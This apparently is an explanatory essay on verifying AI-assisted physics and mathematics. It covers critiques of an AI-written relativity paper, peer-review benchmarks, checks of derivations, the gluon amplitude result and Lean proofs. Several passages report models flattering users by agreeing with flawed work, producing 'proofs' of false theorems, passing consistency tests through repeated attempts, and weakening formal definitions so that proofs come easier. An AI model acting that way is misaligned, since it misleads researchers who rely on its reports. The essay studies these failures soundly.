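In the comments under Oppenheim's post, Hsu pointed out that the Kaplan–Rajendran theory fails the criterion, although Kaplan and Rajendran believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument. He suggested that the new conditions might be "more powerful than you think". On his podcast he described the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, and rejected the charge that he had published "slop". This is a fair defence of the equation, since a necessary condition can rule out some bad theories and miss others. But Hsu also concludes in the paper that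 state-dependent evolution generally violates the condition. For local theories such as Weinberg's, that conclusion depends on his separate argument that distant operators may stop commuting.

Other physicists found that argument weak. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, objected that it shows only that commutation need not survive, not that it fails. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, called the paper's central claim incorrect. In the standard formulation, the field operators evolve under the ordinary linear Hamiltonian and continue to commute, so a local nonlinear theory satisfies the condition. Diósi therefore considers the equations of such a theory compatible with relativity, although measurements can still produce faster-than-light effects. Oppenheim counts those effects as a violation of relativity. Diósi and Oppenheim thus disagree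 about Weinberg's theory, but both reject Hsu's reason for ruling it out. A later paper, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026), also treats Hsu's analysis as rebutted and gives locality of the Hamiltonian density as the criterion.

Kajuri was kinder about the idea itself, which he said would have impressed him from a graduate student. He thinks the criterion may still be useful against theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, where the nonlocality is hidden in the averages. But he pointed to a 1994 result by Torre and Varadarajan, which GPT-5 had not connected with the problem. They showed that in more than two dimensions, quantum fields generally can't evolve between arbitrary slices as the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation assumes. Hsu answered that this obstruction affects large changes of slice, whereas his criterion uses infinitesimal ones. Kajuri put this to Varadarajan, who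 replied that the infinitesimal changes are ill-defined too.

In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit called the paper nonsense. A commenter who signed as Sabine thought this somewhat harsh, and Sabine's view seems more accurate. The paper's broad conclusion has held up poorly, but its critics haven't shown that the equation is algebraically wrong, and its application to the Kaplan–Rajendran theory may still hold if someone can repair the foundations.

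### Models that agree with the researcher

Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models of the time, all missed the flaw when he asked them to review the paper. GPT-5.1 noticed that the paper contributed nothing new, but Gemini praised it as a breakthrough until Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. All three identified the flaw only after explicit prompting, and GPT-5.1 then replied that his "challenge was exactly the right one". He doesn't say how many times he tried, and newer models may do better.

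This tendency to agree with the user, known as sycophancy, makes a model's opinion hard to interpret. Oppenheim saw it again with a paper in Nature on gravity and entanglement. He told a model that the paper contained at least two significant mistakes, and it couldn't find them, but it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed once he supplied a critique. It might have accepted a bad critique just as readily. A user can test this by also giving the model a deliberately false objection and seeing whether the model rejects it. Models can also accept false theorems. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, BrokenMath, in which researchers altered statements to make them false and asked models to prove them. The best model supplied a "proof" about 29% of the time.

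### When three models agree and are wrong

In his C-parameter project, Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, then had GPT and Gemini check it. The models caught many of one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Schwartz considered agreement among all three a good sign, but he still found a few places where all of them had missed terms. None seemed able to correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a convention for removing the infinite parts of integrals in quantum field theory along with certain constants, including log 4π. The models couldn't resolve a leftover log 4π. They were probably trained on many of the same textbooks and papers, which use several versions of the convention.

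An example with invented numbers shows how much shared blind spots matter. Suppose that every model misses the same 10% of errors, and that each model independently misses 20% of the rest.

- One checker misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28% of errors.
- Three fully independent checkers, each with a 28% miss rate, would all miss 0.28³ = 2.2%.
- These three checkers all miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20³ = 10.7%.

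The share of errors that all three checkers miss is almost five times what it would be if the checkers were independent. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because that share can never fall below 10%. Of the errors that get past all three, 93% are ones that models of this kind all miss, so another round of checking would probably miss them too. A check that works differently, such as a numerical test, may find them.

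Nobody knows how often models make the same errors in derivations, but on other tasks their errors often overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. They gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset and 42% on another, where chance would give 13%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong option. Errors may overlap less when models review papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found surprisingly little correlation between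 the errors that different models could catch.

### How often models reject flawed work

Researchers can test how well a model critiques papers by planting errors in real ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did this with 15 recent astrophysics preprints. The mathematical errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose units made no sense. The models wrote a referee report in response to either a one-sentence request or 978 lines of instructions.

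| Model | Mathematical errors found, one-sentence request | Mathematical errors found, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 45.2% |

Each figure is based on only about 40 errors, and most have a margin of error of 12 to 19 percentage points. Even so, the choice of model clearly matters a lot. Most of the reviewers the team tested raised false alarms less than 10% of the time, but mathematics was the main source of those alarms, so a researcher can't accept every objection.

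Logical errors seem harder to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, result or conclusion. Three systems built on a large Qwen model mentioned the error in 15–21% of cases, and the best system tested did so in 27%. These errors are closer to the flaw in Hsu's paper, where the conclusion went beyond what the equation could show.

Models also rarely rate an idea as weak. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while AI judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference. The judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1,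 were much less capable than the best models of 2026, so the result may not hold for current models.

### What makes a better critic

It helps to start a fresh session, so the critic doesn't see the conversation that produced the work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh one. The clearest lesson is to avoid repeated reviews in the same session, although Schwartz found that repeated requests turned up further errors in his project.

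A critic from a different developer may help more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used the same material, which Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its different origin. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reviewed Claude's work no better than Claude did. Similarly, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak verifier, couldn't identify errors in stronger models' mathematics. Some evidence suggests that origin itself matters. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answer than another model's, even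 though it wasn't told which model had written each answer.

Instructions to look for faults can make a large difference to some models, as Gemini's scores in the astrophysics test show, but they barely affected GPT-5.5. Checking each step separately can also help. In *Theoria* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 79 of 95 flawed proofs when it judged each proof as a whole and 90 when it checked the steps separately. Most of the improvement came from proofs with hidden premises, which are unstated assumptions. GPT-5.5 caught 20 of these 32 proofs when judging them as a whole and 29 when checking step by step. A verifier that checked this way in Hsu's project might have challenged the argument that distant operators stop commuting, but it would still have needed a separate instruction to check whether the criterion tested for nonlinearity at all.

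Some researchers now use models from different developers together and still redo the work themselves. For *Perfect non-local quantum computation is impossible* (2026), OpenAI's models produced the successful proofs under human guidance, and Anthropic's Claude reviewed them. The human authors then checked, simplified and rewrote every proof.

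## Checking a derivation by independent means

Rewriting every proof by hand is slow. A researcher can find many errors sooner with checks that don't depend on whoever, or whatever, produced the derivation. Each check can reveal only some kinds of error, as a short example makes clear. The identity

(a + b)³ − (a − b)³ = 6a²b + 2b³

is true for all numbers a and b. Suppose an assistant gets one sign wrong and returns 6a²b − 2b³.

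| Check | What the left side requires | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Every term is a product of three factors | Passes | Passes |
| Change the sign of b | The whole expression changes sign | Passes | Passes |
| Change the sign of a | Nothing changes | Passes | Passes |
| Make b very small | The expression approaches 6a²b | Passes | Passes |
| Set a = 0 | 2b³ | 2b³ | −2b³ |
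| Set a = b = 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A physicist who stopped after the first four checks would have accepted the faulty version.

### Dimensions, symmetry and limiting cases

If a and b are lengths, both sides of the identity must be volumes, so the degree check also checks dimensions. It takes seconds and reveals a lost factor or a wrong power: 6ab + 2b³, for example, adds an area to a volume. But it can't detect a wrong sign or a wrong pure number, such as the coefficient in the pendulum formula. It can also miss a wrong power when several quantities have the same units. In Schwartz's C-parameter project, Claude's rule for soft radiation was proportional to ω/Q, while the correct one was proportional to kₓ²/(ωQ). Both are dimensionless in the units that particle physicists use, so a dimensional check would not have revealed the error.

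Symmetry checks take a few minutes and rule out classes of terms. A cubic expression in a and b can contain a³, a²b, ab² and b³. The two sign changes in the table exclude a³ and ab² but do not constrain the coefficients of the other two terms.

A limiting case can supply a coefficient, and checking it takes little work if someone already knows the answer in that limit. It misses any term that vanishes in the limit, so checking at small b does not catch the faulty −2b³. The opposite limit, a = 0, removes the other term and exposes the error. The first five checks in the table prove the identity, because 6a²b + 2b³ is the only cubic expression that passes them all. This is rarely possible in research, since the researcher seldom knows the form of the answer in advance.

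### Conservation laws and other consistency conditions

A result may also have to satisfy an equation. If a is a position and b a time, the left side of the identity describes two wave profiles that move in opposite directions at the same speed. It must therefore satisfy the wave equation, which requires the second derivatives with respect to a and b to be equal. Both are 12b for the correct version, but they are 12b and −12b for the faulty one. The wave equation is also a conservation law, because it means that a certain total over a stretch of positions changes only by what flows in or out at the ends.

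This check detects errors that the symmetries allow, but an answer twice as large as the correct one would also pass. Checking conservation of energy has similar gaps. A solution in which a pendulum stays motionless at 1 radian conserves energy perfectly, although no real pendulum does this.

Software can make such checks easy. *fieldsmith* (2026) presents a code library for classical field theory. A researcher enters a Lagrangian, the formula that defines a theory, and checks whether a current is conserved or a proposed solution satisfies the field equations. A reader can test a published paper's claims in the same way.

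In some fields, physicists rely mainly on consistency conditions for evidence. Seiberg duality is the proposal that certain pairs of different quantum field theories describe the same physics at low energies, and nobody has derived it from a fixed set of axioms. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) turns some of the standard tests into exact symbolic computations that a program can run thousands of times. In one test, the program calculates a rational number from the particles in each theory, and the two numbers must agree. A mismatch rules out the proposed pair, at least as the program encodes it, while a match shows only that this test found no inconsistency. For a typical good pair, the program gives a verdict on 11 of its 23 checks and marks the rest as unjudged.

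Passing a check is weaker evidence when whoever produced the answer can keep trying until something passes. Yu gave language models 145 pairs of theories, each with a deliberate error in one theory, and asked them to repair it. With a single attempt per case, DeepSeek-Chat produced a pair that passed in 8 to 17 cases per run. With up to eleven attempts, it did so in 58 to 65. Some of these pairs may not be true duals. To guard against the easiest tricks, Yu's program hid the numbers behind each failure, applied a stricter final test in most cases, and rejected any answer that copied the other theory in the pair, since a theory matches itself on every test.

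Researchers can also do the final check themselves. In *Carleman Estimates for Wave Equations on the Half-Line* (2026), an AI system proposed candidates for a function that the proof needed. The paper reports that its authors derived the screening criteria and verified the final choice by their own analysis.

### Substituting numbers

The quickest way to expose the faulty identity is to set a = b = 1. For polynomial identities, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the chance that a test at a random point misses an error. Let P, the difference between the two sides, be a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere, and draw each variable independently and uniformly at random from a finite set S. Then P equals zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable, the bound holds because at most d of the |S| possible values can be roots of P. Induction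 on the number of variables proves the general case.

For an identity test, P is the difference between the two sides, and here d = 3. If a and b are drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999, then |S| = 1000, and a false identity of this degree passes with probability at most 3/1000, or 0.3%. A second independent point reduces the limit to 0.0009%. The test catches the faulty version more often than the lemma guarantees. That version differs from the true one by 4b³, which is zero only when b = 0, so it passes one test in a thousand on average.

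The 0.3% is the chance that a wrong formula passes, which is different from the chance that a formula that has passed is wrong. If 600 wrong formulas were each tested at one random point, up to 1.8 would pass on average. With two points each, about 0.005 would. The points must also be random, and the producer must not know them in advance. For instance, adding a spurious 4ab² to the faulty version makes it give the correct value of 8 at a = b = 1.

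Zhang and colleagues note in their benchmark's procedures that a numerical case can disprove a general claim but can't prove it. Polynomials are a partial exception, because enough exact values determine them. For example, a cubic identity in two variables is true if both sides agree at all 16 points of a 4-by-4 grid.

Researchers also use random substitution beyond polynomials. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, looked for an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical thin threads of energy left over from the early universe. Their system combined Google's Gemini Deep Think with a search program and explored about 600 candidates. It checked each candidate by comparing its Python function with a high-precision numerical integral at random parameter values. The system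 discarded over 80% of the candidates for algebraic errors or numerical breakdown, and ended up with six solution methods.

One of the six methods still contained an error, a missing factor of 4j + 1 in a denominator. A larger version of Gemini found it after a researcher opened a new session and asked it to verify the proofs. The model also showed that the corrected method was equivalent to one of the others, which led to a simpler final formula.

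Before comparing numbers, a researcher must make sure that both formulas use the same conventions, or two correct derivations may appear to disagree. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a grading system that first fixes these conventions, including the sign convention for distances in spacetime. It then runs the model's function and a reference function on a range of inputs and requires agreement to within 10⁻⁶. The range matters as much as the tolerance because at some inputs, such as a = 1 and b = 0.001, the faulty identity is off by less than one part in a million.

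### Where random points can mislead

The lemma covers polynomials and extends easily to ratios of polynomials, but many formulas in physics are neither. Some functions, such as the logarithm of a complex number, have a branch cut, a line across which the value jumps because mathematicians have had to choose one of several possible values. The rule log(xy) = log x + log y holds for all positive numbers, so it passes every test on positive numbers. At x = y = −1, however, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2πi. If x and y point in random directions in the complex plane, the false rule still passes three tests out of four. A researcher has to choose test points on each side of the cut.

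An asymptotic expansion gets more accurate as some quantity becomes very small or very large, but its two sides are almost never exactly equal, so the researcher can check how fast the error shrinks instead. In the pendulum formula, the first omitted term is proportional to θ₀⁶, so halving a small angle should divide the error by about 2⁶ = 64. With the correct coefficient, halving the angle from 1 radian divides the error by about 68. With the wrong coefficient, 1/3072, the error falls only by a factor of about 17, close to 2⁴ = 16, so the mistake must be in the θ₀⁴ term.

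Floating-point error, the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic, can make a correct formula look wrong or hide a mistake. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits. For a = 10⁸ and b = 1, the correct and faulty right-hand sides are 6 × 10¹⁶ + 2 and 6 × 10¹⁶ − 2, which the computer rounds to the same number. The left side is less accurate still, because it subtracts two nearly equal cubes, each stored only to about the nearest 134 million. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem here. Brenner and colleagues report six methods, one of which failed completely for the 20th harmonic because of numerical problems, although its derivation was sound.

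### Computer algebra and a second derivation

A computer algebra system can expand the difference between the left side and the faulty right side and return 4b³ in a fraction of a second. For polynomials this check is conclusive, provided that the user typed the right expressions and the software has no bug. For broader classes of expressions, including some that combine exponentials, sines and absolute values, no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas are equal. If the program fails to reduce a difference to zero, the formulas may still agree, as with many of the answers that Liu and colleagues tested. Substituting numbers is often a good next step, because a clear mismatch at a valid point proves that the formulas differ.

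Confirming a simplification is also much easier than finding one. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys draws on a doctorate in particle physics to explain that a "Simplify" command is rarely enough for long expressions, because the user has to know which manipulations to apply, in what order, and how to group the terms.

All the checks so far test a result after the fact. A second derivation by a different route starts again from the assumptions. For the identity, write x = a + b and y = a − b, and use the factorization x³ − y³ = (x − y)(x² + xy + y²). The first factor is 2b. The second is

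(a + b)² + (a + b)(a − b) + (a − b)² = 3a² + b²

The product is 6a²b + 2b³. This route doesn't expand a cube, so it avoids any error made in expanding one. In research, a second route may take as long as the original derivation, and both routes start from the same assumptions. For instance, neither a second derivation nor a proof assistant would have revealed that Hsu's relativity criterion doesn't test for nonlinearity.

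### Numerical certificates

Some theorems depend on a computation too large to do by hand. A numerical certificate establishes the result of such a computation rigorously, often by using exact fractions. For example, at a = 1 and b = 1/3, both sides of the correct identity equal 56/27, while the faulty version gives 52/27, and rounding can't explain the difference because the arithmetic is exact.

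The other way is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. The program rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding can't push the true value outside. Suppose a and b each lie between 1 and 2. Then a + b lies between 2 and 4, and a − b between −1 and 1, so (a + b)³ − (a − b)³ must lie between 8 − 1 = 7 and 64 + 1 = 65. The true range is 8 to 64, so the result is slightly loose, but it covers infinitely many points, which sampling cannot do. Splitting the ranges into smaller pieces gives a tighter answer but takes more computing time.

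A certificate covers only the computation. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) divides a computer-assisted proof into two steps. An analytical reduction turns the theorem into a finite list of claims about numbers, and a certified computation establishes those claims. If the reduction is wrong, the theorem can be false even when the computation is correct. Suppose someone wants an upper limit on (a + b)³ − (a − b)³ for the same ranges, and first expands it incorrectly as 6a²b − 2b³. Interval arithmetic proves that this expression is at most 48 − 2 = 46, but the original expression equals 64 at a = b = 2.

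Tian and Narayanan apply this distinction to recent results in information theory. Papailiopoulos used several AI agents to bound the capacity of the binary deletion channel, which drops some of the bits sent through it without marking where they were. The bounds determine the capacity to within a hundredth of a bit, and exact or interval computations support the numbers. But Tian and Narayanan consider the result provisional because the agents audited one another and Papailiopoulos said he did not fully understand the proof. They have more confidence in a counterexample showing that Marton's inner bound, a formula for how fast one transmitter can send to two receivers, is not always optimal. The counterexample also relies on interval arithmetic, but two experts reportedly checked the non-numerical parts.

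This seems the right way to judge such work, because computing more digits or running the program again would not repair a faulty reduction. It also suggests that an expert with limited time should start with the few pages that connect the theorem to the computation.

### The gluon amplitude

The gluon result of February 2026 shows how several of these checks can support one claim. It concerns collisions in which one gluon has negative helicity, meaning that its spin points against its motion, and all the others have positive helicity. According to textbooks, the amplitude for such a collision is zero at tree level, the simplest approximation. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found that the standard argument for this fails when the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime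 with two time dimensions, so the result is about the structure of the theory and makes no predictions for colliders.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how the work was divided. The physicists calculated the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand. The six-gluon expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case where one gluon comes in and the rest go out, noticed a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number n of gluons:

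A = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × the product, from m = 2 to n − 1, of [sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2…m)]

In the half-collinear case, a two-component vector describes each gluon, and the vectors sum to zero. For vectors (x, y) and (x′, y′), sg is the sign of yx′ − xy′, either +1 or −1. The label 2…m stands for the sum of vectors 2 to m. The amplitude is therefore always −1, 0 or 1.

Anyone can test the formula on a small case. For four gluons, the hand calculation gave

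½[sg(2,3) sg(4,1) + sg(1,2) sg(3,4)]

and the simplified form is

¼[sg(1,2) + sg(2,3)][sg(3,4) + sg(4,1)]

If gluons 2, 3 and 4 have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, 1), gluon 1 must have (−3, −4). The signs sg(1,2) and sg(2,3) are then both −1, while sg(3,4) and sg(4,1) are both +1, so each expression equals −1.

This agreement is weak evidence, though, because there are only three possible values and a wrong formula could easily give the right one. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma doesn't help, since the amplitude is constant within each region of momentum space and jumps at the boundaries. A formula could be wrong in just one small region that random points rarely reach. Four correct base cases also can't guarantee that the pattern holds for every n.

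The formula therefore needed a general proof. An internal version of GPT-5.2 worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The published proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds each amplitude from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. When one gluon comes in and the rest go out, all but one of the terms in the recursion vanish, and rewriting the remaining term gives the formula.

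Guevara and colleagues checked the solution by hand against the recursion. This is the strongest of their checks, because the recursion determines the amplitude completely. They also used Weinberg's soft theorem, which says what must happen as one gluon's energy goes to zero. For gluon n, the amplitude must become the one for n − 1 gluons multiplied by

½[sg(n−1, n) + sg(n, 1)]

It takes little algebra to show that the formula passes this test. Since all the vectors add up to zero, the sum of vectors 2 to n − 1 is minus the sum of vectors 1 and n. The last factor of the product, with its share of the powers of 2, therefore becomes the required expression, and the other factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons. Like the small-b check, the soft theorem can't rule out an extra term that vanishes in the limit, so it couldn't have replaced the recursion. The formula also satisfied several identities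 that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders.

These checks took much longer than producing the conjecture. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, the group spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. Outsiders have had less information to work with. Krys, who spent four years on such amplitudes, noted that OpenAI hadn't released the transcripts. Krys could just about understand the proof with serious effort, but didn't fully follow its first step.

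Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, provide a partial check from outside the original group. They recalculated the three- and four-gluon amplitudes and one representative five-gluon term by a different method, light-cone gauge, and their results matched. For larger numbers of gluons they relied on the published work. Their calculation supports the surprising claim that these amplitudes aren't zero, but the general formula still depends on the proof and the original group's hand checks. These are still good support, because the proof is short enough for specialists to follow and the recursion gives a definite standard to check against.

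The same group soon extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. GPT-5.2 Pro used the gluon paper as a guide to derive the new amplitudes and draft a preliminary version of the new paper. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that much of the time between the two results went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up.

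## What a computer-checked proof does and does not establish

The physicists behind the gluon formula checked its proof by hand. A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step mechanically, once someone has formalized the theorem and its proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the cube identity from the previous section and its proof take four lines:

```
import Mathlib

theorem cube_difference (a b : ℝ) :
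    (a + b)^3 - (a - b)^3 = 6 * a^2 * b + 2 * b^3 := by
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a community library that held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems in September 2026, according to Krippendorf and colleagues. The next line names the theorem and declares that a and b are real numbers, which Lean writes as ℝ. It adds no other condition, so the theorem covers every pair of real numbers. The third line is the statement, with an asterisk for multiplication and ^ for powers. The symbol := separates the statement from the proof, and "by" means that the proof consists of tactics, which are commands that build a proof automatically. This proof needs only one tactic, ring, which proves identities that follow from the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication.

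Every object in Lean has a type, which specifies what kind of thing it is. The type of a, for example, is "real number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The ring tactic writes a proof term for the identity, which nobody needs to read. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks that the term has the right type. If it does, the statement follows from the definitions, the axioms and Lean's logical rules. If someone changes the last plus sign in the identity to a minus, ring fails, and so would any other tactic, because the new statement is false.

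### Why it no longer matters who wrote the proof

In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, and they consider it a natural fit for AI. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the truth of the formal statement doesn't depend on whether the model guessed the proof or failed a thousand times before finding it. The kernel rejects a proof with even one bad step, whereas a prose derivation with one bad step in fifty can look convincing.

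This also makes repeated attempts less worrying. A wrong pair of quantum field theories could pass Yu's consistency tests, which covered only part of the claim, but the kernel checks the whole proof. If the statement stays fixed, a model that keeps trying can succeed only by finding a valid proof or a bug in the software.

In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, cites the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved a $1,000 Erdős prize problem and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

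But the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which any other follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. On the forum Tildes, skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of the incident. A separate checking program called nanoda didn't have this flaw, but the release notes for the repaired version, Lean (2026), warn that one proof can exploit different bugs in both programs, as Kumar demonstrated with a flaw in nanoda that its developers had just fixed.

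Such bugs are a minor worry for an ordinary lemma, since a model would have to find one and build a proof around it. A correct proof of the wrong statement is a much more likely problem.

### What people still have to check

Suppose a paper contains the faulty cube identity, which ends in −2b³. Lean will accept it if the theorem also assumes that b = 0, because the wrong term then vanishes. A reader who saw the formula and the word "verified" but missed the extra condition would wrongly believe that the formula holds in general. Lean will also accept the faulty identity if the file declares, as an axiom (a statement accepted without proof), that b³ = 0 for every real number b, which implies that 1 = 0. A related command, `sorry`, stands in for a missing proof so that an author can supply it later.

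Definitions can differ from what a reader expects. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so even the correct identity would be false if a and b were natural numbers instead of real ones. For a = 0 and b = 1, the left side would be 1 and the right side 2. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, explain a similar convention called junk values, in which Lean gives ill-defined expressions an arbitrary value. For example, dividing by zero gives zero. This can mislead a reader only if such an expression occurs in the theorem's statement or the definitions behind it, not if it occurs only inside the proof.

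Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project published a guide to these problems, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, in November 2026. It includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Setting a, b and c to zero and n to 3 gives a counterexample. Lean accepts the theorem as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it. Failed attempts to prove a statement therefore tend to expose an error that makes it false, but not one that makes it too easy to prove.

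Xena reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 collection of mathematics papers, about 38 of the 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The corollary is an impressive result, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. But someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the conjecture itself.

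A subtler mismatch arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee that reviewed the proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" because it didn't establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. An existence theorem shows only that something has the listed properties, and if the list is too short, a different theory may have them too. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues had described their main task as comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

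A paper also makes claims in prose that its formal theorem doesn't cover, such as a remark that the method extends to a related case. Tian and Narayanan point out that a formal proof doesn't support these claims.

### How to catch a mismatch

The best protection is for a person to write the statement and leave only the proof to the model. A tool called Comparator is built around this division of labour. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, one file contains the trusted statement, usually with sorry in place of a proof, and a second file contains the submitted solution. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement and uses only the axioms on a permitted list. The list normally has three entries:

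- propext, which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other;
- Quot.sound, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as one number;
- Classical.choice, which picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Comparator can also run the proof through nanoda. Without Comparator, a reader can add `#print axioms cube_difference` to the file, and Lean will list every axiom the proof depends on, including the one that `sorry` adds.

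The reader also has to run the code. Rute (2025) complained on the Lean community's forum that proofs by cranks and AI systems often didn't even compile. Compiling can also take a lot of memory. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena describes how it exhausted the memory of an ordinary machine. Anthropic had to lend a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Running such code in a sandbox is wise, since a program written by an AI system could in principle delete the user's files.

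However, nobody has to read all 13 million lines to know what they prove. The theorem's statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib already defines. Other statements are harder to check. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence that no group was left out, because the theorem would then be false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But a definition so loose that it covered extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof doesn't rule out that error.

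For definitions like these, Krippendorf and colleagues recommend proving known special cases, symmetries and limits, much as a physicist would test a formula. Models are good at generating such tests but less reliable at writing the definitions. They may make a definition too narrow or add an assumption that makes the proof easier.

### Formalizing physics

In physics, proving a faithful formal statement doesn't show that the model describes the real system. Krippendorf and colleagues give the example of a particle with a positive mass and a velocity. Lean can prove that its kinetic energy, defined as ½mv², is never negative, but the proof doesn't show whether a slow-moving particle without charge or spin is the right model for an experiment. Theorem names can also mislead, since one called "kinetic energy formula" may only repeat the file's definition of kinetic energy as ½mv².

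Formalizers can take the equations of a model as hypotheses, without deriving them from fundamental laws, and prove what follows. The result is then conditional on those equations. Krippendorf and colleagues advise writing such assumptions into the theorem instead of declaring them as axioms, because incompatible axioms could make every later result worthless.

Approximations are harder, because physicists often don't specify how close an approximation is. The pendulum formula, for example, uses the sign ≈, which has no exact meaning. A formal version could be

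|T/(2π√(L/g)) − (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072)| ≤ 0.0003 θ₀⁶, for 0 < θ₀ ≤ 1

This is a precise statement about an ideal pendulum, and someone could prove it in Lean. With the wrong coefficient, 1/3072, it would be false. But many physics papers give no such bound, and finding one can take more work than the original derivation. Experiments must still determine whether a real clock has a light enough rod and little enough friction.

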